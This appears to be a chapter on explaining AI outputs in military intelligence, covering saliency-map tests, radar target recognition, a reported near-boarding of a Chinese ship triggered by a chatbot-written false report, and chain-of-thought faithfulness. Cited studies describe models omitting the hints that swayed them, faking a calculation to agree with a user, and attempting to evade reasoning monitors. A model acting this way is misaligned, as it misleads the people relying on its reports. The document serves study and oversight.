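A heat map that highlights the building may still be unfaithful to the model, because a method could highlight any prominent object whatever the model did. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, stayed the same and closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without any training. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomised, although they had lost their pattern of positive and negative values.

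Researchers still use these checks. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to detectors, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied them to a new type of image classifier. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and that Guided Backpropagation passes when each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label. Passing is also weak evidence because it shows only that the map depends on the model. The map could still be wrong about which region mattered.

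A stronger test compares the explanation with a known answer. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on text classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, which made them simple enough to understand without an explanation. LIME recovered more than 90% of the words that mattered. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a neural network with what happened when researchers altered those features. The scores had a correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect, and their correlation with its direction, up or down, was near zero or not statistically significant. These figures do not carry over directly to heat maps, which score regions of an image rather than internal features.

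Explanation methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means that they rank the inputs identically, 0 that the rankings are unrelated). They also cite a proof that no method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements, and conclude that asking which explanation is correct usually makes no sense until someone has chosen the requirements. *XAI-Units* (2025) addresses this disagreement with standard tests for comparing methods. An analyst could run several methods and trust only what they agree on, but two methods that use the same black reference image can share the same error.

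Even the measures of faithfulness can conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that three common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. An invented case shows how this happens with two of them. A detector scores an image of two similar launchers inside a fence:

| Visible in the image | Score |
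|---|---|
| Everything | 0.80 |
| Everything except one launcher | 0.80 |
| Everything except the fence | 0.60 |
| One launcher only | 0.60 |
| The fence only | 0.10 |

One explanation gives one of two launchers as the reason for the alert, and another gives the fence. "Sufficiency" measures how far the score falls when only the named part is kept, and a smaller fall is better. The launcher explanation does better on this measure, with a fall of 0.20 against 0.70 for the fence. "Comprehensiveness" measures how far the score falls when the named part is removed, and a larger fall is better. Here the fence explanation does better, with a fall of 0.20 against zero for the launcher, because the other launcher is still in view. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an evaluator has to justify the choice of measure by how the explanation will be used. Sufficiency is the better measure for testing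 whether one launcher is enough to trigger an alert. Comprehensiveness is better when the analyst suspects that one launcher is a decoy and wants to know whether the alert would remain without it.

How the test removes a region also matters. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, lists three choices the results are sensitive to: patch size, what replaces the patches, and whether the test measures the score of the predicted class or the correct one.

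### Results on satellite and radar images

Klotz and colleagues show that removing part of a satellite image can be a badly misleading test of how that part affected the model's output. When they blacked out a rectangle of farmland, the model's confidence that the image showed farmland rose from 0.90 to 0.99. A naive reader of this result would conclude that the hidden farmland had been evidence against farmland. But plenty of farmland remained in view, and models are unreliable on images unlike their training data, such as a field with a black rectangle in it.

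They then evaluated five attribution methods with ten measures on three sets of satellite images, and gave each measure a reliability score between 0 and 1. The two measures of faithfulness scored only 0.56 and 0.60. On the one set where they tried alternatives, one of these two reached 0.75 when they removed the least important regions first and filled them with average values instead of black. The most reliable measure, at 0.79, tests whether an explanation stays stable when the image changes slightly, but a stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. On another stability measure, a map of random numbers scored better than all five methods on two of the three sets. In *Explainable Analysis of Deep Learning Methods for SAR Image Classification*, Su, Cui and colleagues (2022) rated Occlusion the most reliable of eight methods for radar images, but they also used a measure of stability,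 so their result has the same weakness.

All five methods beat the random map on both faithfulness measures on all three sets, so their maps carry some information about the model. No method was best throughout, and on one measure Occlusion led on two sets and Grad-CAM on the third. The images showed land cover. The problem with removal should be smaller for a single vehicle, because a patch can hide it completely.

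Radar can image a site at night and through cloud, but *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* (2023) reported that researchers had rarely applied explanation methods to models that use radar images. In one exception, researchers used Grad-CAM to trace a volcano-monitoring model's errors to signals from slopes and salt lakes.

*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows that models can recognise military vehicles in radar images partly from the ground around them. The researchers studied eight models that recognise ten types of vehicle in MSTAR, a set of radar images from the 1990s that is still used as a standard test. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, then calculated a Shapley value for each region. The ground accounted for 27 to 50% of the total, although the models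 were right on 93 to 98% of the test images. The most accurate model relied most on the ground, which accounted for 50% of its total, compared with 27% for the vehicle. Each type of vehicle had its own kind of background in both the training and the test images, so the test accuracy could not reveal this fault. The shares depend on what the researchers put in place of a missing region. Even so, a model with this fault could fail as soon as the vehicles move to different ground.

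Heat maps may also help to detect deception. *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) describes attacks that add false reflections to radar images so that a classifier mislabels them. Maps of the 50 most important pixels covered 55 to 91% of the false reflections, depending on the attack and the classifier, while maps of the top 10 covered 24 to 74%. An adversary can also attack the explanation. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which small manipulations produced arbitrary maps while the prediction hardly changed.

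### Counterfactuals and examples

A counterfactual explanation gives a minimal change to the input that would reverse the result. CREST's *AI and System Developers* (2021), a guide from a British research centre on security threats, gives the example of a refused loan applicant asking what would have happened with lower outgoings. Suppose the missile-site system raises an alert at 0.50 or above. The model returns 0.40 without emissions and 0.20 without tracks, so removing either input cancels the alert. This is more useful to a commander than the shares of 0.45 and 0.25, because it shows that the alert fails if either sign is false.

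Several different changes to the input may each be enough to change the output, and software that reports only one can mislead. If an alert depends on both tracks and emissions but the software reports only the tracks, nobody may think to check whether the emissions came from a decoy transmitter. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that which change is smallest may differ from person to person, and that counterfactuals do not help a user combine the result with information the model lacks.

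Explanation by example shows the analyst labelled images that resemble the new one. If the images most similar to Building 14 are all desert sites with quite different buildings, the analyst has a reason to doubt the score. But the images most similar to the new one may not be the ones that influenced the model's output.

### Should high-stakes systems use interpretable models?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, developers should build models that people can understand directly instead of adding explanations to a "black box". An explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because an explanation that did could replace the black box. If the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, the user does not know which one. An explanation can also predict the black box's outputs correctly from inputs that the black box does not use. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS,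 a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending, with a model that included race. In Rudin's view, they should not have concluded that COMPAS itself depends on race, since it may be linked to race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Heat maps show where the relevant pixels are but not how the model uses them. Rudin shows a picture of a dog for which the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

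Rudin also denies that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require the supplier to report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives.

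The main reply is that this evidence comes from tables of meaningful facts, such as a person's age, whereas a pixel means nothing by itself. A formula with a million pixel weights would be no easier to understand than a neural network. Lundberg and Lee observe that even experts often struggle to interpret the most accurate models for large modern datasets. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images and that interpretability is harder to define for them, but maintains that developers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. One is case-based reasoning, in which the model reaches its result by comparing the image with stored examples.

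Researchers are trying to build such models for military imagery. Wijeratne, Zhang and Kannan (2024), in *PAHD*, designed an explainable network for radar target recognition because commanding officers make the final decision and need more than a label. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) has a similar aim. Li and colleagues found that a model can do well on MSTAR by recognising the ground, so high accuracy on that dataset would not show that these models can replace black boxes in the field.

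Rudin's case is much stronger for the fusion step, which has a few named inputs. Multiplying the odds by 5 for each independent report is an interpretable model, and an analyst can correct it by hand if two reports turn out to share a source. An agency could therefore keep a black-box detector to search 10,000 buildings, combine its flags with other evidence in a transparent formula, and have a person examine the image before anyone proposes a strike. The detector's score would still lack a reliable explanation, but the analyst could see how much the final estimate depends on it.

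## Explaining an assessment written by a language model

The methods described so far divide a detector's numerical output among its inputs. A language model instead produces sentences, often with sources and reasons, so its output can seem to include its own explanation. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, such output nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

### The report on the Chinese ship

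Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Their account rests on four anonymous sources. The Hindustan Times and Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) relay this sequence from it:

1. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting on the manifest (the cargo list) of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The reporting came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.
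2. The chatbot's answer drew on open-source information and secret signals intelligence. It wrongly identified the cargo as components of a nuclear weapons programme.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
4. The military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of the four sources told CNN that armed personnel were preparing to board, and one of those two and a third source said that aircraft were already in the air.
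5. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report more closely. They found that an analyst had produced it with a chatbot and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

The operation did not go ahead. The Indian Express credits this to more experienced analysts, who checked the underlying information. According to Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino*, officials went back to the original data and found inconsistencies. Neither account explains what prompted the check, which may have been routine or a matter of luck.

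The ship's name and the exact date are not public, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) adds that CNN's account does not give the ship's destination. The chatbot could have been a commercial product or a government one. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* raises the possibility of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own platform, but has no evidence that the analyst used it. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed how the report was checked before its release, or whether the analyst knew about the error.

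No official has publicly confirmed the episode. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Three senior Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but their letter relies on public reporting and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", which is that person's judgment of what might have followed.

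The accounts also differ on who combined the open-source and secret material. The Hindustan Times reports that the chatbot did, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* quotes CNN as saying the same. The Indian Express reports that the analyst fed the chatbot a mixture of the two. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, writes that the analyst used the chatbot to combine them.

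How the documents reached the chatbot affects whether its inputs can be traced. An analyst who pasted them in had a list of the inputs, at least for as long as the conversation was kept. If the chatbot searched government holdings by itself, only the software's retrieval log would show which documents it used, and the analyst may never have seen those documents. A chatbot that could run such a search would probably be a government system, because a public chatbot has no access to secret databases.

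### Where the trace broke

An invented example shows how a claim can be stated with more certainty in a report than in the manifest behind it. Vacuum pumps have many ordinary uses, such as packaging food, but some types can also help enrich uranium.

| Step | Text | What the step removed |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest | "Vacuum pumps, 40 units" | |
| Chatbot's answer | "Some pumps of this kind have uses in uranium enrichment, which suggests a possible nuclear link." | The ordinary uses |
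| Formatted report | "The vessel is carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme." | "Some", "suggests" and "possible", and the fact that a chatbot made the link |

In the real case, nobody outside the government knows whether the chatbot invented the cargo or misread a real entry. An invented item would have been easier to catch, because anyone who opened the manifest would see that it was not listed, whereas noticing a misread entry takes some knowledge of pumps.

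The second use of AI added no evidence but changed how the claim looked. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) observes that military decision-makers are used to treating documents in this format as reliable. Chip.pl's *Fałszywy raport AI poruszył wojsko. To już nie jest zabawna halucynacja chatbota* (2026), a Polish commentary, calls the effect "authority laundering" and explains that someone reading a chatbot's answer knows to be wary of it, while the next person sees a normal report that has passed through an analyst.

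Reformatting also makes a claim harder to trace. The formatting model wrote that the cargo was nuclear because the text it received contained that claim, so even a perfect explanation of the report stops at the chatbot's answer. To trace the claim back to the manifest, an investigator needs the first conversation, including the analyst's question, the documents retrieved, the full answer and the version of the chatbot's model. A standard template makes the problem worse if it has fields for likelihood, confidence and sources, because a language model will usually fill them in whether or not anyone has made those judgments.

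The analyst could have kept the trace by linking each sentence of the report to the sentence it came from in the chatbot's answer, and each of the chatbot's sentences to a passage in a source. Analysts probably don't have settled habits for this. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, recently said that its analysts were experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and cite AI output, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, so the errors may not be rare.

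### Citations to retrieved documents

Many chatbots cite sources through retrieval-augmented generation. Software splits a collection of documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way, finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and adds them to the model's prompt, each with a label. The model writes an answer and puts labels after its sentences. It generates these labels in the same way as the rest of the text, so a label does not guarantee that the passage supports the sentence.

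A reader can check whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the model used it.

The existence of a cited source is the easiest thing to check. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked them to identify each article, with its publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages. An agency that searches a closed collection can largely prevent citations to nonexistent documents, because software can reject any label that doesn't match a stored document.

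Checking whether a source supports a statement is harder, because someone has to read the source. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four search engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, tested seven models on 800 medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, the cited sources did not support about 30% of individual statements, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement.

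Specialised collections help but don't remove the problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial research tools built on curated legal databases with more than 200 legal questions. Between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a hallucination, defined as a false statement or a false claim that a source supports a statement. Of these studies, this is probably the closest to an intelligence agency's situation, since the users are professionals searching a controlled collection. Developers have since replaced many of the models in all these studies, so the percentages may be too high for current ones, but that possibility is no reason to skip reading the source.

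A citation can also support the claim without having influenced it. The model may have produced the claim from its training and then attached a passage that happened to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this "post-rationalization" and found that up to 57% of citations in its experiment were unfaithful in this sense. Even when the claim is true and the source supports it, this matters to an analyst who is counting sources, because the claim from training and the document attached afterwards may both go back to the same news story.

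The way to test whether the model used a document is to remove it and run the question again. Suppose the chatbot had a manifest, a secret intercept and a magazine article about smuggling, and cited the manifest and the intercept for its nuclear claim. An examiner reruns the question 20 times for each combination, because the model's answers vary from run to run:

| Documents supplied | Runs with the nuclear claim |
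|---|---|
| All three | 18 of 20 |
| Without the intercept | 17 of 20 |
| Without the article | 3 of 20 |

In this invented case, the claim depended mainly on the article, which the report did not cite, and the secret intercept made almost no difference. A commander who gave the claim extra weight because it seemed to come from an intercept would have been misled. Removing one document at a time misses cases where either of two documents would be enough to support the claim, as with the two launchers inside the fence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by removing random combinations of passages, as LIME does with patches of an image. It measures how the probability of the original answer changes, so it needs access to the model's probabilities.

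If the model still makes the claim after every document is removed, the claim came from the model's training or from the wording of the question. A citation that passes all of these checks may still point to a document that an adversary planted.

### The model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the written steps can affect the answer. But for each token, the model also does a large amount of calculation that never appears as text, so the written steps may leave out reasons that determined the answer.

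In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. One type of hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another put the answer in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint involved something improper, such as an answer the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 20% and 29%.

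Reasoning that left out the hint was on average longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long chain of thought was not a sign that it was faithful. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

An analyst can give such a hint without meaning to. The question "Could this cargo be nuclear-related?" reveals what the analyst suspects, even though it sounds neutral. The model may then give reasons for answering yes without mentioning that the question suggested the answer. Nobody has published the question the analyst asked about the ship. A simple precaution is to ask the same thing in several ways, including "What is the most ordinary explanation for this cargo?", and compare the answers.

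*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models without planting hints. It used pairs of questions, such as whether one place is further south than another and the same question with the places swapped. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, cannot be reporting its real reasons in both. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The rates for DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are far lower than the hint study's figures suggest, partly because contradictory answers are only one symptom of unfaithful reasoning. The test would miss, for example, a bias that led a model to choose the same wrong place in both versions of a question.

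How much a model's written reasoning reveals also depends on the difficulty of the task. A model can use a hint about a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but it may be unable to work through a long problem unless it writes out the steps. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found that when a task was hard enough to require written steps, models had trouble hiding what they were doing, even when researchers helped them. Identifying cargo may or may not require written steps. Recognising a familiar product name doesn't, but matching a manifest against shipping records and intercepts probably does.

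Editing the reasoning shows whether the answer depends on it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short or inserted mistakes and recorded whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely between tasks. Answers given with and without a chain of thought differed in more than 60% of cases on a set of algebra problems, but in less than 10% on three sets of science questions. The models were older and had no special training in reasoning, but the test works on any model whose reasoning the user can edit.

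An analyst, then, can use written reasoning to find a bad argument more reliably than to confirm a good one. If the chain of thought for the ship included the step "vacuum pumps of this type are used only for enrichment", an engineer could have rejected that step whether or not it was the model's main reason. Even if every step looked sound, the reasoning might still omit the true cause of the answer. Some suppliers also show customers only a model-written summary of the reasoning, which adds another layer of AI text between the reader and the answer. Written reasoning may reveal less about newer models if their training makes it less legible or lets them do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

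### A reason requested afterwards

If an officer had asked the chatbot an hour before the boarding why it considered the cargo nuclear, the chatbot would have generated new text. In the original conversation, it could draw on the earlier text and on the internal states that it recalculates from that text. In a new conversation, or after a software update, it would have only what the officer pasted in, and would explain the assessment as it would explain text written by someone else.

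*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a clear mismatch between how the model added numbers and how it said it did. To add 36 and 59, the model used one internal path to estimate the approximate size of the sum and another to work out its last digit, which together gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but learned to do addition separately, in whatever way worked.

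People also give false reasons for their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the one furthest to the right. When asked why, none of them mentioned its position. This is one argument for tradecraft rules like those in Directive 203, under which analysts give sources and arguments that another person can check, rather than relying on their memory of how they reached a judgment. A model's explanation can likewise be based on sources and arguments that a person can check.

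One way to check a language model's explanation of its assessment is to ask for an explanation that can be tested as a prediction. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, had models classify a text and then rewrite it so that the classification would change. They gave the rewritten text to the same model in a new session, and the explanation passed if the classification changed. They also asked models which words had mattered, removed those words and tested again. No type of explanation was reliably faithful. For judging whether a text was positive or negative, rewritten texts worked best with Llama 2, lists of important words with Mistral, and blanked-out words with Falcon.

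An officer could do the same with the ship. If the chatbot names the pumps as its reason for reporting a nuclear cargo, the officer can delete them from the manifest and ask again in a new session. If the chatbot still reports a nuclear cargo, it had some other reason. This takes minutes and requires the original documents and question, but not access to the model's internals.

Some evidence suggests that models have limited access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model while it was processing unrelated text and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, among the best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. An officer cannot rely on an ability that fails this often.

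### Looking inside the model

The remaining approach is to examine the model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to extract information from the activations, such as which answer the model will give.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used probes to test the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On easy questions that mainly required recall, a probe could read the final answer from the activations long before a reader could tell it from the chain of thought. The model had in effect reached its answer but kept generating reasoning as if it had not. On harder questions that needed several steps, the answer formed during the reasoning, and passages where the model changed course, such as "wait, that's wrong", mostly occurred in answers where the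 probe also showed a large shift. The chain of thought was therefore a fair record of how the model reached some answers but not others. A probe could help an analyst tell these cases apart, but it shows only that the activations contain the information, not how the model arrived at it.

The same caution applies to the information about accuracy that researchers have found in models' activations. A warning based on that information might have marked the cargo claim as doubtful, but it could not have shown which part of the manifest the model had misread.

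Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps themselves. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion to Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model's calculations using "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.
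2. They run a prompt through and record which features are active and how strongly each one influences the others and the next word.
3. They remove the weak influences and group similar features, which leaves a diagram of the main steps from prompt to output.
4. They go back to the original model, suppress or replace a feature, and check whether the output changes as the diagram predicts.

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered Sacramento. Replacing features like this is essential because importance scores alone can mislead, as the test of SHAP on internal features showed.

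Two of the results are directly relevant to intelligence reports. In one, a user asked the model to solve a sum that it couldn't calculate and said they had got 4. The model's written reasoning looked like a calculation that confirmed the 4. The diagram showed that the model had worked backwards from the user's number and chosen an intermediate value that would lead to it. This is another example of the hint problem, but here the researchers could see how the model used the hint.

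The other result concerns hallucination. Features that lead the model to decline to answer were active by default, and features for familiar names suppressed them. A familiar name could therefore lead the model to guess instead of declining. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a well-known one that he did not write. A chatbot might make the same kind of error about a familiar shipping company or chemical, although no one has shown that this happened with the Chinese ship.

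The method has severe limits for urgent work. Anthropic's researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The imitation network produced the same next word as the original model only about half the time. The method did not explain how the model chooses which earlier words to attend to, which could be the crucial step when a prompt contains a manifest, an intercept and an article. Tracing a prompt of a few dozen words took several hours of expert work, and an intelligence query with its documents can run to thousands of words.

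It also requires access to the model's internals. Open-source tools let anyone trace circuits in some small models whose developers have published the weights. An agency that uses a commercial model through a remote service would depend on the supplier for that access, and would first have to know which model and version its analyst had used. In the case of the ship, that information is still not public.

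## Recording where the data came from, and how the record is lost

An investigator tracing the nuclear claim about the Chinese ship would need to get the manifest, then find out who supplied it and whether anyone had altered it. Provenance is the record of where an item of data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. Agencies keep parts of this record in source citations, file logs and database histories. Unless something links those parts, a reader cannot trace a judgment back to its data.

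### A provenance record as a graph

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published PROV, a common format for recording provenance. As Friedman, Rye and colleagues explain in *Provenance-Based Interpretation of Multi-Agent Information Analysis* (2020), it has three kinds of element:

- Entities are things with some fixed content, such as an image, a document, a database entry or a judgment.
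- Activities happen over a period of time and use or produce entities. Running a detector is one, and so is writing an assessment.
- Agents are the people, organisations or programs responsible for activities or entities.

PROV records which entities an activity used or generated, which agent carried out the activity, and which earlier entity a later one derives from.

Suppose a report on Building 14 makes three judgments. Judgment 1 is that the building is probably a missile store, which both the detector's flag and an informant support. Judgment 2 is that new missiles probably arrived there on Tuesday. It is based on a radio intercept about a delivery of unspecified goods to the building, so it also depends on judgment 1. Judgment 3 is that lorries use the east gate, based on lorry tracks the analyst saw in the satellite image.

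```
satellite image --> (detection) --> flag ----+
      |                                      +--> (assessment) --> judgment 1
      |             informant's report ------+                         |
      |                                                                v
      |             radio intercept ------------> (assessment) --> judgment 2
      |
      +-----------------------------------------> (assessment) --> judgment 3
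```

Activities are in parentheses. The drawing leaves out the agents, which are the detector (with its version number) and the analyst. Its arrows follow the flow of information, whereas PROV's links point backwards from each product to its origins. Software can follow those links in either direction.

### Withdrawing a source

If the informant turns out to be unreliable, the agency needs to find every judgment that used the informant's report. Software can do this by listing, for each judgment, every set of sources that would be enough to support it. *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context* (Friedman, Goldman and colleagues, 2020) calls this list the "environment" of a judgment m, written E(m). Judgment 1 has two sets, {image} and {informant's report}. Judgment 2 has {intercept, image} and {intercept, informant's report}, and judgment 3 has only {image}.

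To withdraw a group of sources N, the software deletes every set that contains a member of N:

E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}

A judgment with no sets left has lost all its support.

| Withdrawn | Judgment 1 (missile store) | Judgment 2 (delivery) | Judgment 3 (east gate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informant's report | Image remains | Intercept and image remain | Unaffected |
| Satellite image | Informant's report remains | Intercept and informant's report remain | No support |
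| Radio intercept | Unaffected | No support | Unaffected |
| Image and informant's report | No support | No support | No support |

The paper takes an empty result as proof that at least one member of N is necessary for the judgment. That is correct when N contains a single source but can be wrong when it contains several. In the last row, for example, judgment 1 needs at least one of the image and the informant's report, but neither one is necessary by itself.

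A judgment that keeps some support may still need a different likelihood term. In the earlier example, two independent reports gave a probability of 74% and one gave 36%. If the flag and the informant's report have that weight, withdrawing the informant's report changes judgment 1 from "likely" to "unlikely", even though the graph still contains a path to judgment 1. An analyst should reassess every judgment downstream of a withdrawn source. The graph can also expose double counting. If the record shows that the informant's only source was the satellite image, the informant's report depends on that image, and withdrawing the image leaves all three judgments unsupported.

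US intelligence on Iraq shows the harm that missing links between records can cause. The Silberman-Robb commission, which investigated that intelligence for the president, reported in 2005 on a defector who had described mobile biological weapons facilities. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) decided in May 2002 that he was a fabricator and issued a notice, but did not recall his reporting on the facilities. Months later, analysts used that reporting again, and it contributed to the October 2002 estimate and to Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech at the United Nations. A linked record would have let the DIA attach its warning to the original report and to everything analysts had derived from it.

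### Two systems built on PROV

Friedman, Rye and colleagues built such a tool, DIVE (Dynamic Information Validation and Explanation), with funding from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. DIVE extends PROV so that people and programs can attach their own ratings of confidence and likelihood to any element, even if they disagree with each other.

Their fictional example concerns a cargo ship, the *Lady Ada*, and the claim that it was once in the United States. Three paths lead to the claim: the ship's transponder, an article from an invented shipping news service, and an invented Twitter post. Because a ship reports its own position through its transponder, an analyst may want to know what support remains without self-reported data. Switching off that data disables the transponder path and leaves the other two. If the analyst also switches off named entity recognition, the software step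 that finds names of ships and places in text, the claim loses all its support, because the article and the post, which looked like separate sources, both depended on that kind of software. An investigator could use the same test on a report like the one about the Chinese ship to see whether any path to the nuclear claim avoided the chatbot.

DIVE can also pass confidence ratings along the graph, though its rules for combining them are crude. In the paper on plans, a step that needs several inputs gets the lowest of their ratings, and a conclusion with alternative supports gets the highest. A conclusion with two supports rated 0.6 is therefore rated 0.6, and removing one support doesn't change that, although agreement between independent sources should raise the rating. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest Bayesian methods as an improvement. They also rate a document's confidence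 at 0.1 on the Directive 203 scale, although that scale covers only likelihood.

DIVE depends on complete logs. If a program records its sources incorrectly or leaves some out, withdrawing a source can give a misleading result, so Friedman and colleagues argue that an organisation should admit only programs that log properly. They treat each program as a single step, so the graph contains the detector but not the images that trained it. They had not yet tested whether analysts reason better with the tool.

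An analyst using DIVE traces a conclusion back to its sources, whereas an earlier prototype traced the effects of a change forwards. Steven Wark and colleagues from Australian and US defence laboratories describe the prototype in a workshop collection, *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (Madumal, Singh and colleagues, 2018). They added PROV to a command system that lets one operator supervise more than a dozen autonomous vehicles. A component monitors the messages between the system's programs and logs what each program used and produced. When someone updates an intelligence report, software follows the links from that report to the vehicles' tasks. It then notifies the operator that an aircraft's task may need reassessment and explains why, using a timeline, a map and an animated presenter. The paper demonstrates the mechanism but gives no results from tests with operators.

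### How provenance becomes unknown

Both systems assume that each supplier of data records its origin and passes the record on. Developers of commercial language models often withhold this record, so it is lost at the start of the chain. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave no details of how the company had built the training set. Such secrecy remains common. In the 2025 edition of the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, an academic survey of AI companies, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though new questions may explain part of the fall. The survey found that training data was among the subjects on which companies were most opaque. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but an analyst cannot tell from a summary whether a particular document was in the training set.

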